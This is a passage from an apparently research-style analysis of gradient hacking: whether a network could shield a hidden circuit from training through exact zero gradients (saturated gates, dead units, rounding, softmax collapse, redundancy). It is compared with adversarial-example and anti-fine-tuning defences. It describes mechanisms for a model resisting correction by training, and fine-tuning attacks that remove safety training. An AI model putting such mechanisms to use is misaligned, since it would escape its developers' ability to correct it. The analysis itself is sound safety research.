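With the default epsilon, a constant gradient of 10⁻¹⁵ moves the parameter by one ten-millionth of a learning rate per step, which is almost the same as a gradient of zero. The difference between tiny and zero matters more as epsilon shrinks. Adam-atan2, which has no epsilon, would take most of a full step for the gradient of 10⁻¹⁵ but no step for the gradient of zero. If the gradient falls to zero after a period of larger values, momentum carries the parameter about 9 learning rates further.

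A zero gradient leaves a parameter where it is, but it doesn't bring the parameter back if something else moves it. In the comments on Larsen and Kwa's challenge, one commenter proposed adding a layer that estimates the gradient and connects to nothing else. Another replied that the layer's weights could then vary without affecting the loss, so training would not undo a small change to them.

Weight decay shrinks weights even when their gradients are zero. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, AdamW halves such a weight about every 69,000 steps. Over a run as long as OLMo 2's 930,000 steps, the weight would shrink by a factor of about 11,000. A circuit that relied on zero gradients would therefore have to be stored in parameters that the developer exempts from decay, unless it only needed to last through a short run.

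### Units that are off, multiplied by zero or flat

The simplest source of exact zeros is a ReLU. If its input is negative on every training example, its output and derivative are exactly zero, so the unit's incoming weights get no gradient. Its outgoing weights get none either, because their gradient is a multiple of the unit's output. Weight decay doesn't necessarily reactivate the unit, because shrinking the incoming weights and the bias by the same factor doesn't change the sign of the input.

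If a subnetwork's output f is multiplied by a weight w that equals zero, the subnetwork's weights also get a gradient of zero. But the gradient for w is f times the gradient of the loss with respect to the product, which is usually not zero, so Adam moves w by about 0.0001 in the first step. From then on, the subnetwork's weights receive their ordinary gradients multiplied by about 0.0001, and Adam cancels that factor. A trainable zero weight therefore protects a subnetwork for about one step. The protection lasts longer if the zero comes from a ReLU gate that is off, because the gate's input then gets no gradient.

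A staircase function could in theory pass information while blocking gradients, because its output differs from step to step but is flat on each one. Two ReLU units can build a single stair:

s(x) = ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − 1)

This is 0 when x is negative, rises to 1 at x = 1/k, and stays there. On the upper step both units are on, and their slopes of k and −k cancel, so x gets a gradient of zero. However, each unit has its own copy of k, and the two copies get opposite nonzero gradients. After one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.0001, the slopes differ in size by 0.0002, so they no longer cancel, and the weights behind x get a gradient that Adam can enlarge. On the lower step both units are off, so nothing changes, but the output there is zero.

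### Rounding in the gate example

Computers store numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so a saturated unit's computed derivative can be exactly zero even though its true derivative is positive. In the gate example, σ(z) is about 1 − e⁻ᶻ for large z. Once e⁻ᶻ is less than half the gap between 1 and the next smaller representable number, σ(z) rounds to 1. Backpropagation usually computes the sigmoid's derivative as σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), which is then 1 · (1 − 1) = 0.

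The threshold depends on the number of significant binary digits, b. If the software computes the sigmoid as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the denominator rounds to 1 when z exceeds b·ln 2. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) derives this rule for a closely related calculation. A perfectly rounded sigmoid has a slightly higher threshold, (b + 1)·ln 2. The last column shows how negative z can become before a closed gate's gradient falls below the format's normal range.

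| Format | Significant binary digits | Open gate's gradient is zero above, using 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | Open gate's gradient is zero above, with perfect rounding | Closed gate's gradient survives to about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | 6.2 | −87 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 | 17.3 | −87 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 | 37.4 | −708 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, an open gate's gradient becomes exactly zero at about z = 17.3, before it would have shrunk to Adam's default epsilon at 18.4. In bfloat16, a faster but less precise 16-bit format, it becomes zero at 6.2, where the true gradient is about 0.002, or 200,000 times epsilon. With accurate arithmetic, Adam would close that gate in 62,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, but with bfloat16 it receives a gradient of zero.

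The two ends of the sigmoid behave differently because the number format can represent extremely small values near 0, while its last digit limits how close a value can get to 1. A gate near 0 therefore keeps a usable gradient for much longer, and epsilon slows its updates long before rounding does. A gate stuck near 0 doesn't help a gradient hacker, though, because a closed gate blocks the circuit's influence.

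Adam can bring a gate to the rounding threshold by itself. If opening the gate lowers the loss, z rises until the computed gradient becomes zero, and momentum carries it slightly further. If the data then change so that closing the gate would help, the computed gradient is still zero and the gate stays open. Weight decay can undo this. With a coefficient of 0.1, decay lowers z by about 0.6 learning rates per step at z = 6.2, so z returns to the range where the computed gradient is nonzero within about 15 steps. From z = 30 in 32-bit arithmetic, decay takes about 55,000 steps to bring z down to 17.3, and Adam can close the gate from there.

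Developers can also remove the zero by changing the formula. The derivative of the sigmoid equals σ(z)·σ(−z), and when z is large, the second factor is close to 0, where the computer can store it accurately. With this formula, the gradient stays nonzero up to about z = 87 in both bfloat16 and 32-bit arithmetic.

Rounding can also cancel a step after Adam has computed it. Near 0.1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 0.1 leaves it unchanged. Developers usually avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, a step of 0.0001 disappears only for weights larger than about 2,000.

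### Softmax collapse

The loss calculation at the end of a classifier or language model saturates in the same way. A softmax turns the network's logits, one for each possible answer, into probabilities. Let the margin m be the correct answer's logit minus a smooth maximum of the others. The loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the gradient for the correct logit is about −e⁻ᵐ when m is large. Standard software adds e⁻ᵐ to 1, and in 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to 1 when m is above about 16.6, so both the loss and this gradient become exactly zero.

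Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse. They trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Networks trained on such tasks often memorize their training examples first and learn to answer new questions much later, which is known as grokking. When collapse began, performance on new questions stopped improving. Collapse came earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic, and on smaller datasets it came before any improvement. Artificially setting the correct answer's gradient to zero had much the same effect, which supports the claim that the zeros caused the stall. The weights for wrong answers still received updates.

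That last detail affects how long the zeros last under Adam. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Grokking or Glitching?*. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for the logits add up to zero. Once the correct logit's gradient becomes zero, the small positive gradients for the wrong logits are no longer balanced. They push the average of the output weights in one direction and the average of the incoming features in the opposite direction, and each change strengthens the other. Both averages grow exponentially until some examples' margins fall back below the threshold. The correct logit's gradient then returns suddenly, while Adam's v is still very small.

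In their runs, the exact zero was temporary, and when it ended, Adam's updates to the output layer grew more than 40-fold, from typically around 10⁻⁵ to about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The loss returned to the level of random guessing. Liu and colleagues argue that this explains the slingshot effect, for which Thilak and colleagues had no satisfactory theory. The loss spikes appeared in all 20 runs on small images, which covered four architectures, but not in a fifth architecture, ResNet18. Switching only the loss computation to 64-bit arithmetic removed them.

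Exact zeros have a less dramatic effect with minibatches. After a million steps of training an image network on batches of 256, Liu and colleagues found that about half of the examples had a loss of exactly zero. The remaining examples kept Adam's averages active, so there was no spike. In a 110-million-parameter language model, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had zero loss, mostly in highly predictable text such as "example.org". Examples like these add almost nothing to a parameter's gradient, but the rest of the batch still contributes to it.

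Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrote the calculation so that it never adds the small term directly to 1. This restores the correct gradient up to a margin of about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic, and it eliminated the slingshot spikes in their tests.

Their experiments also come close to testing the gate calculation, because the margin saturates much as a gate's logit does. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 31 with strong weight decay, using epsilons of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶. The margin should stop growing when the gradient is about as small as epsilon, which happens at margins of about 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. The measured margins were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. With the standard calculation in bfloat16, the margins stayed between 5.1 and 5.8, close to the rounding threshold.

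Barron and colleagues ran a further test with epsilon at zero, using LaProp, a relative of Adam that divides each gradient by its typical size before averaging. The margin kept rising until about 81, where the gradients became too small for 32-bit numbers. This is good evidence that an optimizer of this type keeps moving a saturated logit for as long as the computer can represent its gradient. The logit moved further into saturation because that lowered the loss, and many weights contributed to the movement. The researchers also note that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

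According to Barron and colleagues, the usual softmax in attention rounds only the largest score's gradient to zero. The other scores keep small gradients, so Adam could raise them and narrow the gap with the largest, although epsilon would slow this when the gap is wide. An attention weight stuck near 1 would therefore be less well protected than an open sigmoid gate in the same number format.

### Dead units

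Networks trained in the ordinary way often contain dead units, which are off for every input anyone has checked. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) call a unit dead if it becomes inactive on the entire training set and stays that way. They counted dead units in ResNet-18, an image network with 3,904 convolutional filters, treating a filter as inactive if its outputs stayed below 0.01. With Adam, the number of dead units rose suddenly early in training and was larger at higher learning rates. More than 90% of the units that were inactive at some point were dead at the end.

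Their explanation is that noise in an active unit's gradients moves its weights around and can push it into the inactive region. Once there, it gets no gradient and no noise, so it can return only if its inputs change. In a simplified model, they treat the weight as a random walk that stops at zero, and prove that it eventually stops with probability 1. A unit can thus reach zero gradient by accident. When they trained small networks with artificial noise that also reached the inactive units, far fewer units stayed dead, because the noise could push them back.

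Large language models that use ReLU have many dead units too. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran Meta's OPT models on over 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the units never activated. Nearly all the dead units were in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues caution that some of these units may respond only to patterns too rare to appear in their data.

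A unit that fires on one token in 10 million has about a one in seven chance of not firing at all in a test of 20 million tokens. In training with a million tokens per batch, the same unit would fire in about one batch in ten, which is often enough for Adam to move its weights. A unit that looks dead in the test may therefore have received gradients regularly during training, and so may not have been protected.

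Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained ReLU language models with AdamW and a mild penalty on activations to make them sparse. At the strength they recommend, the penalty lowered performance very little, and over 30% of the units stayed off for an entire step of about a million tokens. Those units' weights received no gradient in that step, but they may have received some in other steps.

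Dead units also sometimes recover. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that training can turn on units that were off for a whole batch. In that experiment, few units switched off in the first 8,000 steps, and many more did later. Earlier layers keep changing, so a unit's inputs can shift even when its own weights don't. A gradient hacker that relied on a dead unit would also have to prevent earlier layers from changing that unit's inputs.

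These results show that exactly zero gradients are common in ReLU networks, but they don't show a unit using them to keep its influence, since a unit that is off doesn't affect the output. Cetin and colleagues point out that many recent language models use smoother functions such as SiLU (also called Swish). SiLU's derivative at an input of −20 is about −4 × 10⁻⁸, which is still larger in magnitude than Adam's default epsilon, so Adam could revive such a unit unless its gradient were too small for other reasons.

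### What a shielded circuit could still do

A saturated tanh is the clearest example of a unit that is flat but still active. In 32-bit arithmetic, its output rounds to exactly 1 or −1 once the magnitude of the input exceeds about 9. In bfloat16, this happens above about 3.5. The computed derivative is then exactly zero.

Suppose the layers before the unit output +12 when they detect a certain feature in the text and −12 when they don't. The unit passes on one bit for each input, and the weights that produced the bit get no gradient through it. Ten such units could pass on up to 1,024 different combinations of bits. The calculation behind them could be as complicated as the network allows, and gradient descent could neither improve nor remove it, as long as those weights affected the loss only through these units.

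The weights that read the bit, by contrast, get gradients of ordinary size. If a later unit multiplies the bit b by a weight w, the gradient for w is b times the gradient of the loss with respect to the product, and b is always 1 or −1. If the bit makes predictions worse, Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001 can reduce a weight of 0.1 to zero in about 1,000 steps. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, it would take about 5,000 steps, which is still short compared with a pretraining run. The circuit that computes the bit would survive intact, but the bit would no longer affect predictions.

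A gradient hacker could put the reading weights behind another saturated unit so that they get no gradient, but other weights would then have to read the new unit. However long the chain is, it has to end in weights that affect the loss and get ordinary gradients. At the end of the chain, the bit is protected only if it is useful to the rest of the network, because training then tends to keep the weights that read it. A gradient hacker could still keep a calculation that helps, or one that does harm rarely enough for the benefits to outweigh it.

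### Gao's list and the argument about redundancy

Leo Gao, who wrote the summary of the EleutherAI discussion in 2021, gave a list of ways to protect a subnetwork. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* names four:

- using a structure that the architecture fixes in place, so there are no weights to change;
- a stop-gradient, which passes information forward but no gradient back, for example through a staircase or floating-point errors;
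- giving some other part of the network a reason to keep the subnetwork as it is;
- multiplying the subnetwork's output by zero.

Gao saw problems with all of them. The architecture might not offer a suitable structure, and it wasn't obvious that a network could learn a staircase or keep one stable. The other part might move the subnetwork to serve its own function, and a subnetwork multiplied by zero can't affect anything.

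Blocking gradients also conflicts with using them to steer training. In the design that the group considered, the hacker wants training to improve one part of the network towards a goal it chooses. A separate mechanism makes the whole network perform badly when that part does badly. The mechanism must stay fixed, but gradients must still pass through it, or the part that the hacker wants to improve would receive no gradients. Gao concluded that stop-gradients couldn't protect the mechanism, only the functions that choose the hacker's training data, and that a fixed structure in the architecture was probably the best option for the mechanism.

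Gao also raised two possibilities that depend on how people train models. The first is in reinforcement learning, where a language model picks discrete tokens and reads them back as input, and backpropagation doesn't pass through the picking. But training adjusts the probabilities of the picked tokens directly, so the weights that chose them still get gradients. The second is to exploit loss scaling. Some 16-bit formats have a narrow range, so developers multiply the loss by a large number to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and reduce the multiplier if any gradient becomes too large. Part of a network that produced huge gradients might force the multiplier down until the hacker's own gradients rounded to zero. Gao suggested investigating this but did not test it. Training in bfloat16 usually doesn't need loss scaling, because that format has a wider range.

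A commenter on the post proposed a fifth method, redundancy. Suppose two separate circuits each make the network produce the output the hacker wants. Changing any single weight in either circuit would not change the output, because the other circuit would still produce it. The gradient for each weight should therefore be close to zero.

Gao objected that gradient descent changes all the weights at once, so robustness to changes in one weight guarantees little. The commenter replied that each component of the gradient is still zero if changing that weight alone has no effect on the loss. The commenter is right about exact zeros, because if every component is zero, the whole step is zero. But the original claim was that the gradients would be close to zero, which isn't enough against Adam.

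Gao then offered a proof. Suppose a function C(f₁, f₂) combines the outputs of the two circuits and is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. For redundancy to protect both circuits whenever they agree, both partial derivatives of C must be zero wherever f₁ = f₂. Let g(x) = C(x, x), the combined output when both circuits give x. By the chain rule, the derivative of g is the sum of the two partial derivatives, so it is zero for every x and g is constant. So the circuits have no influence on the output whenever they agree, which defeats the purpose of protecting them.

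The commenter objected that C could still depend on f₁ and f₂ when they differ, and that the proposal didn't involve a dedicated combining function that makes the network fail if the circuits disagree. Gao answered that losing all influence when the circuits agree is a problem if the method is meant to protect many different functions.

The disagreement is about whether the protection must hold for every shared value or only for the values that the circuits actually produce. If C = min(f₁ + f₂, 1) and both circuits output 1, their sum is 2, so C stays at 1 when either output falls slightly, and both partial derivatives are zero. But at f₁ = f₂ = 0.3 both derivatives are 1, so Gao's condition fails and the proof does not apply. The flat part of the minimum protects the two circuits while they hold a switch on, which a single saturated unit can also do, so the second circuit adds little except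 a spare. Gao's proof does rule out protection for a signal that varies continuously, provided the network's functions are continuous. Rounding makes them slightly discontinuous, and Gao treated floating-point tricks as a separate case.

### How exact must the zero be?

Whether the gradients must be exactly zero depends on epsilon. Suppose a parameter has a small, steady gradient and must move by less than 1 during 930,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. With Adam's default epsilon of 10⁻⁸, the gradient must stay below about 10⁻¹⁰. With an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁵, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁷, and without an epsilon the gradient must be exactly zero. Plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 would allow gradients of up to about 10⁻⁵, a limit 100,000 times looser than Adam's with the default epsilon. If 768 weights with steady inputs of size 1 feed a gate, and their combined effect on the gate's input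 must stay below 1, the limit for each weight's gradient is about 768 times lower.

These limits apply to the gradient after averaging over a minibatch, so the protection has to hold on almost every token. In a batch of 4.2 million tokens, as in OLMo 2's pretraining, one token with a gradient of 1 contributes about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the average. If every batch contained such a token, the gradient would be about 2,000 times too large at the default epsilon. Gradients like this in only a few batches would do less damage, moving each weight by at most about 32 learning rates each time.

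A saturated tanh that passes on a bit must switch between its two flat ends without ever landing on the steep part between them. Suppose that for each value of the bit, the unit's input varies from token to token with a normal distribution. The table shows how many tokens would land on the steep part, depending on how many standard deviations the average input is from it.

| Distance in standard deviations | Tokens on the steep part, per batch of 4.2 million | Tokens on the steep part, in 3.9 trillion |
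|---|---|---|
| 4 | 130 | 120 million |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.1 million |
| 6 | one in every 240 batches | 3,800 |
| 7 | one in every 190,000 batches | 5 |
| 8 | almost never | 0.002 |

At a distance of 5, the circuit leaks in most batches, and at 7 it leaks a few times in the whole run. Real activations often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the required distance would probably be larger. The unit's inputs also have to stay that far away while training changes the layers that feed it. Nobody appears to have measured how far the inputs of real saturated units stay from the steep part over a full training run.

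Zero gradients that come from cancellation are especially fragile. Barron and colleagues trained a student network to match the output of its teacher, starting from an exact copy of the teacher. The correct gradient was zero, so the student should not have changed. But the standard software computed two probabilities by slightly different routes and subtracted them, leaving a rounding error of about 10⁻³ in bfloat16 and about 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. Adam enlarged the error. In bfloat16 the student drifted away from its teacher and lost accuracy, and in 32-bit arithmetic the two briefly diverged. A circuit that relied on two gradients cancelling, like the staircase made of two ReLU units, would face the same problem even if its weights cancelled perfectly.

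The easiest way to keep a gradient at exactly zero is to do nothing on the training data. A circuit that switches on only for inputs that never occur in training gets no gradient, and it can't affect the loss. A bit that never changes during training is slightly different, because the weights that read it do get a gradient. Suppose a later layer computes w·b + c, where b is always 1 in training, w starts at 0.1 and the bias c starts at 0. If the best value of the sum is 0, Adam lowers w and c at the same speed and stops when w is 0.05 and c is −0.05. The bit now has no effect in training, but half of its original weight remains. If a new input later changed b to −1, the sum would be −0.1. Weight decay would shrink w further over time, but the gradient would not, because the sum is already at its best value on the training data.

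## How did other defences built on hard-to-follow gradients fare?

Most defences that rely on hard-to-follow gradients have delayed attackers without stopping them. For image classifiers, researchers made it hard to calculate which small changes to a picture would cause a mistake. For language models, they have tried to make released weights resist harmful fine-tuning. These experiments are the closest available comparison to a network that protects itself with tiny gradients. Many of the image attacks use only the gradient's sign, so they also show in a simple setting how a tiny gradient differs from one of exactly zero.

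### Attacks that use only the sign

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. An attacker with a copy of the network can keep its weights fixed and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method then moves every pixel once, by the same amount s:

x′ = x − s · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here L is low when the network gives the answer the attacker wants. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit. Standard PGD is therefore sign descent on pixels, so it moves a pixel with a tiny gradient as far as any other, as Adam does with a parameter whose gradient is tiny but steady.

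Pixels with tiny gradients get stuck when an attack's steps are proportional to the raw gradient instead of using only its sign. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), seven steps of standard PGD, which uses the sign, pushed 86.9% of pixels to the perturbation limit. Seven raw-gradient steps pushed only 59.1% there and left many pixels where they started. The paper's own method attacked better than standard PGD while pushing only 70.6% of pixels to the limit, so moving more pixels doesn't fully explain an attack's success.

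Leaving out the sign can also make a test misleading. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence whose developers had tested it using PGD without the sign. At one setting, the attack succeeded only 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. A loss calculated directly from the logits worked much better. Cross-entropy gradients can vary in size by several orders of magnitude, and the paper concludes that the missing sign explains the difference. Without it, the attack's steps shrank along with the gradients, as SGD's do.

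### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation made gradients so small that they rounded to zero, so taking their sign no longer helped attackers. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) describes the procedure. The defender trains a network whose final softmax divides the logits by a temperature well above 1, then uses that network's output probabilities to label the training data. The defender trains a second network on those labels at the same temperature, then uses it at a temperature of 1.

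The protection comes from the change of temperature. During training, the second network learns to produce logits about T times larger to compensate for the division by T, and at a temperature of 1 these larger logits are no longer divided. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the combined size of the logits for each image averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. This saturated the softmax so much that in most cases its gradient was zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In the defence's original tests on handwritten digits, an existing attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

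Carlini and Wagner then showed that the networks were still vulnerable. They replaced the loss with one calculated from the logits, which bypasses the saturated softmax. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried, and the distillation temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how much they had to change an image. They also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients, by making images that strongly fooled an ordinary network.

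Another remedy is to divide the logits by T again before the softmax, which returns its inputs to a normal size, as *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains. In the gate example, this would be like calculating the gradient at z = 1 when the gate is really at z = 100. With the division, a general-purpose optimization method worked again, but the fast gradient sign method still failed. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why, so rounding may not have been the only obstacle for that attack.

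Later work also distinguishes tiny gradients from zero ones. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) notes that the gradient's sign in principle doesn't depend on its size, but gives no direction once the computer rounds the gradient to zero. It recommends a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) found that multiplying a network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 markedly changed its measured accuracy under PGD, even though this scaling leaves its classifications unchanged.

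*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) puts the boundary at a gradient of about 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. This limit applies when software computes the gradient by subtracting from 1, as it does for an open sigmoid gate.

These attacks confirm the arithmetic of sign descent but leave out much of what happens in training. The weights don't change, the attack lasts several thousand steps at most, and each pixel belongs to only one image.

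### Obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defended network "does not have useful gradients" for an attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable. They tested nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, seven of which relied on obscured gradients. They fully defeated six of those seven and partly defeated the other.

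They found three ways the defences obscured gradients and developed a remedy for each. The last column lists the closest equivalent in training.

| Type | Cause | Remedy | Equivalent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Operations with no useful derivative, or numerical errors | Run the network normally, but use a smooth approximation when calculating gradients | Staircase functions and rounding |
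| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the input or network | Average the gradient over the randomness | Gradient noise |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Very long chains of computation | Optimize a different variable that avoids the chain | Saturation |

All three remedies change how the attacker calculates the gradient. Athalye and colleagues considered the choice of optimizer far less important than taking many steps. In ordinary training, large batches already average out noise and Adam enlarges small gradients, but nothing replaces a shattered gradient with a smooth approximation.

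Athalye and colleagues also list it as a sign of obscured gradients when random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Developers could in principle look for a protected gate similarly, by testing large changes as well as slopes. At z = 20 the gate's slope is almost zero, yet lowering z by 25 would cut the loss from nearly 1 to 0.007. Finding that change by random trial among billions of parameters would be very difficult, so the test would be more practical for a few suspected units.

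### Ill-conditioned losses

Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data can remove a language model's safety training, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to slow harmful fine-tuning while leaving other fine-tuning easy. For example, Huang and colleagues insert a layer into the model, and other methods reshape the loss.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tried to slow training by giving the loss very unequal curvature. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For a bowl-shaped loss and a suitable learning rate, each step of gradient descent multiplies the squared distance to the best parameters by at most 1 − 1/κ. When κ is large, this factor is close to 1, so progress can be very slow.

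They tested this mainly on linear models. In a task that used data on house sales, their method raised the condition number for the unwanted task about 19-fold and lowered it for the permitted task to about a twentieth of its original value. They then trained a linear model on top with gradient descent, choosing the best step size at every step, and the unwanted task converged more slowly. Because this test used plain gradient descent, it doesn't establish how the protection fares against Adam. They also applied the method to two image networks, using SGD with momentum to build in the protection.

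In the simplified rare-word problem of Kunstner and colleagues, if the rarest token is 10,000 times rarer than the most common one, the condition number is 10,000 and gradient descent needs about 6,900 steps to halve the rare token's parameter. Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 takes about 600 steps to move it from 1 to 0.5. Adam loses much of this advantage if every parameter affects both a steep and a flat direction of the loss, because fluctuations in the steep direction then increase the number Adam divides each parameter's update by.

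### Plateaus tested against AdamW

The experiment closest to protection by tiny gradients is in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026). They argue that a large condition number isn't enough, because harmful training can still make quick progress where the loss is steep. Their method, BECON, therefore also creates plateaus, where the gradient of the loss on harmful examples is small. During safety training, BECON takes a trial step of fixed length in the direction that would reduce the harmful loss fastest, and penalizes the model for any reduction in that loss. For a short step, the reduction is roughly the step's length times the gradient's length, so the penalty shrinks the gradient.

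Their theory covers plain gradient descent on the full dataset, but they tested BECON against AdamW. The attacks fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on harmful examples with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows the share of the model's answers that an automatic classifier then judged harmful.

| Learning rate | Passes through the data | Learning rate × passes | Harmful answers |
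|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5 | 0.00005 | 1.0% |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.0001 | 3.4% |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 0.0002 | 27.5% |
| 0.00005 | 5 | 0.00025 | 34.3% |
| 0.0001 | 5 | 0.0005 | 47.9% |
| 0.00001 | 50 | 0.0005 | 50.2% |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 | 54.5% |

BECON protects strongly against short fine-tuning at a low learning rate, but the protection is mostly gone after longer fine-tuning or at a higher learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. The learning rate multiplied by the number of passes predicts the result well; the two runs with a product of 0.0005 ended within about two percentage points of each other.

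We would expect this pattern if AdamW crossed the plateau at a steady speed. When Adam closes a gate from z = 20, the loss barely changes until z gets close to zero. A wide plateau can therefore delay a visible change even under Adam, for a time proportional to its width divided by the learning rate. The results don't prove this explanation, because plain gradient descent would also make progress roughly in proportion to learning rate times steps. Telling the two apart would require repeating the attack with SGD or measuring how far the parameters moved.

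A separate experiment compared the parts of BECON. It simulated a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and controls the settings itself, which is closer to a fixed training run. The data included 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. With ordinary safety training, 23.9% of the model's answers were harmful after fine-tuning. Enlarging the condition number reduced this to 20.1%, creating plateaus reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both reduced it to 3.7%. Flatness therefore helped much more than uneven curvature in this test. In the tests with public weights, protection also lowered accuracy on a set of school science questions from 76.3% to 71.7%.

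### Ten defences at five learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, testing ten earlier defences on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. Most of these defences try to make a model forget hazardous biology. Rosati and colleagues retrained each model on that subject with AdamW, using learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ and otherwise standard PyTorch settings. They then counted the steps each model needed to score above 60% on a biology test.

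At the lowest rate, most of the defences appeared to work, and several models were still below 60% after 510 steps. At the highest rate, all ten models passed 60% after an average of 20 to 126 steps, compared with 10 for the undefended model. The slowest model to recover was one whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of its training data, which removes knowledge instead of hiding it behind difficult gradients.

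The lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁶, also limited how far AdamW could move the weights. In 510 steps, a parameter with a steady gradient moves about 0.0005. One defence, TAR, failed after 126 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and after 66 steps at 10⁻⁵, a distance of about 0.0006 in both cases. Covering that distance at 10⁻⁶ would take about 600 steps, so the run may have ended too early to break TAR. Other defences, such as RepNoise, resisted the lowest rate for longer than this calculation predicts.

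Rosati and colleagues consider flattening the loss a weak strategy. The largest stable learning rate for gradient descent is inversely proportional to the curvature, so a flatter loss lets an attacker use a higher rate. They say a more targeted way of reducing curvature might give some resistance. Their argument assumes that somebody raises the learning rate. Nobody does that for one flat gate in a fixed training run, but Adam has a similar effect when it divides by a small √v. Nguyen's results are consistent with this view, since BECON's plateaus also failed as a defence when the learning rate rose.

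### Making the loss steeper

SpecDef, a defence by Rosati and colleagues, does the opposite by making the loss extremely steep in some directions. It multiplies the strongest components of some weight matrices by a large number and compensates elsewhere, so the model's outputs stay almost the same. Scores on standard tests changed by no more than about one point. But learning rates high enough to train the protected model make it diverge, which the researchers define as a doubling of its perplexity. With a multiplier of 10,000, every AdamW run in the biology test diverged within about 20 steps, and accuracy stayed near its starting value of 20%.

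Small multipliers can speed up harmful training instead of slowing it. Adam's scale invariance helps explain this, because a step of the same length lowers the loss more on a steeper slope. Once the loss is steep enough, the same step overshoots and damages the model.

They also tried three optimizers designed to account for the shape of the loss. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each parameter, and Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole.

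| Optimizer | Lowest multiplier tested at which every run diverged |
|---|---|
| Sophia | 1,000 |
| AdamW | 2,500 |
| AdaHessian | 10,000 |
| Muon | 100,000 |

Muon withstood the largest multipliers, but Rosati and colleagues judged it roughly comparable to Adam overall. They tested each optimizer at different learning rates, so the exact order matters less than the fact that all of them diverged. They also say that these optimizers easily overcame the earlier defences. The table covers steepness, so it doesn't show how quickly Muon or Sophia would move a saturated gate.

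Rosati and colleagues also prove that slowing training in this way cannot stop an attacker with enough knowledge and resources.

### How a self-protecting network would differ

People built all of these defences with methods that a network in training doesn't have. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the gradients of the harmful loss and trained the model to shrink them. Rosati and colleagues edited the weight matrices directly. A gradient hacker would have to reach a protected state through ordinary training updates and keep its own gradients small while the rest of the network kept learning. None of these experiments shows a network doing either.

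These defences also faced a different opponent than a gradient hacker would. An attacker can try several learning rates, train for longer or replace the loss, and many of the defences failed after such changes. In a pretraining run, developers usually set the learning-rate schedule in advance and don't adjust it for a gate they haven't noticed. That would help a gradient hacker, since several defences held at a low learning rate. But a run as long as OLMo 2's 930,000 steps, at a learning rate of 0.0001, could move a parameter with a steady gradient by 93, about 180,000 times as far as in the 510-step test at 10⁻⁶.

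Finally, Rosati and colleagues count a ruined model as a success, because the attacker can't use it. A gradient hacker, however, needs the network to keep working. If it surrounded itself with steep walls like SpecDef's, a training step that hit one could destroy the hacker along with the rest of the network, and the developers could then restore an earlier copy of the weights and lower the learning rate.

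## Do Muon and other recent optimizers change the answer?

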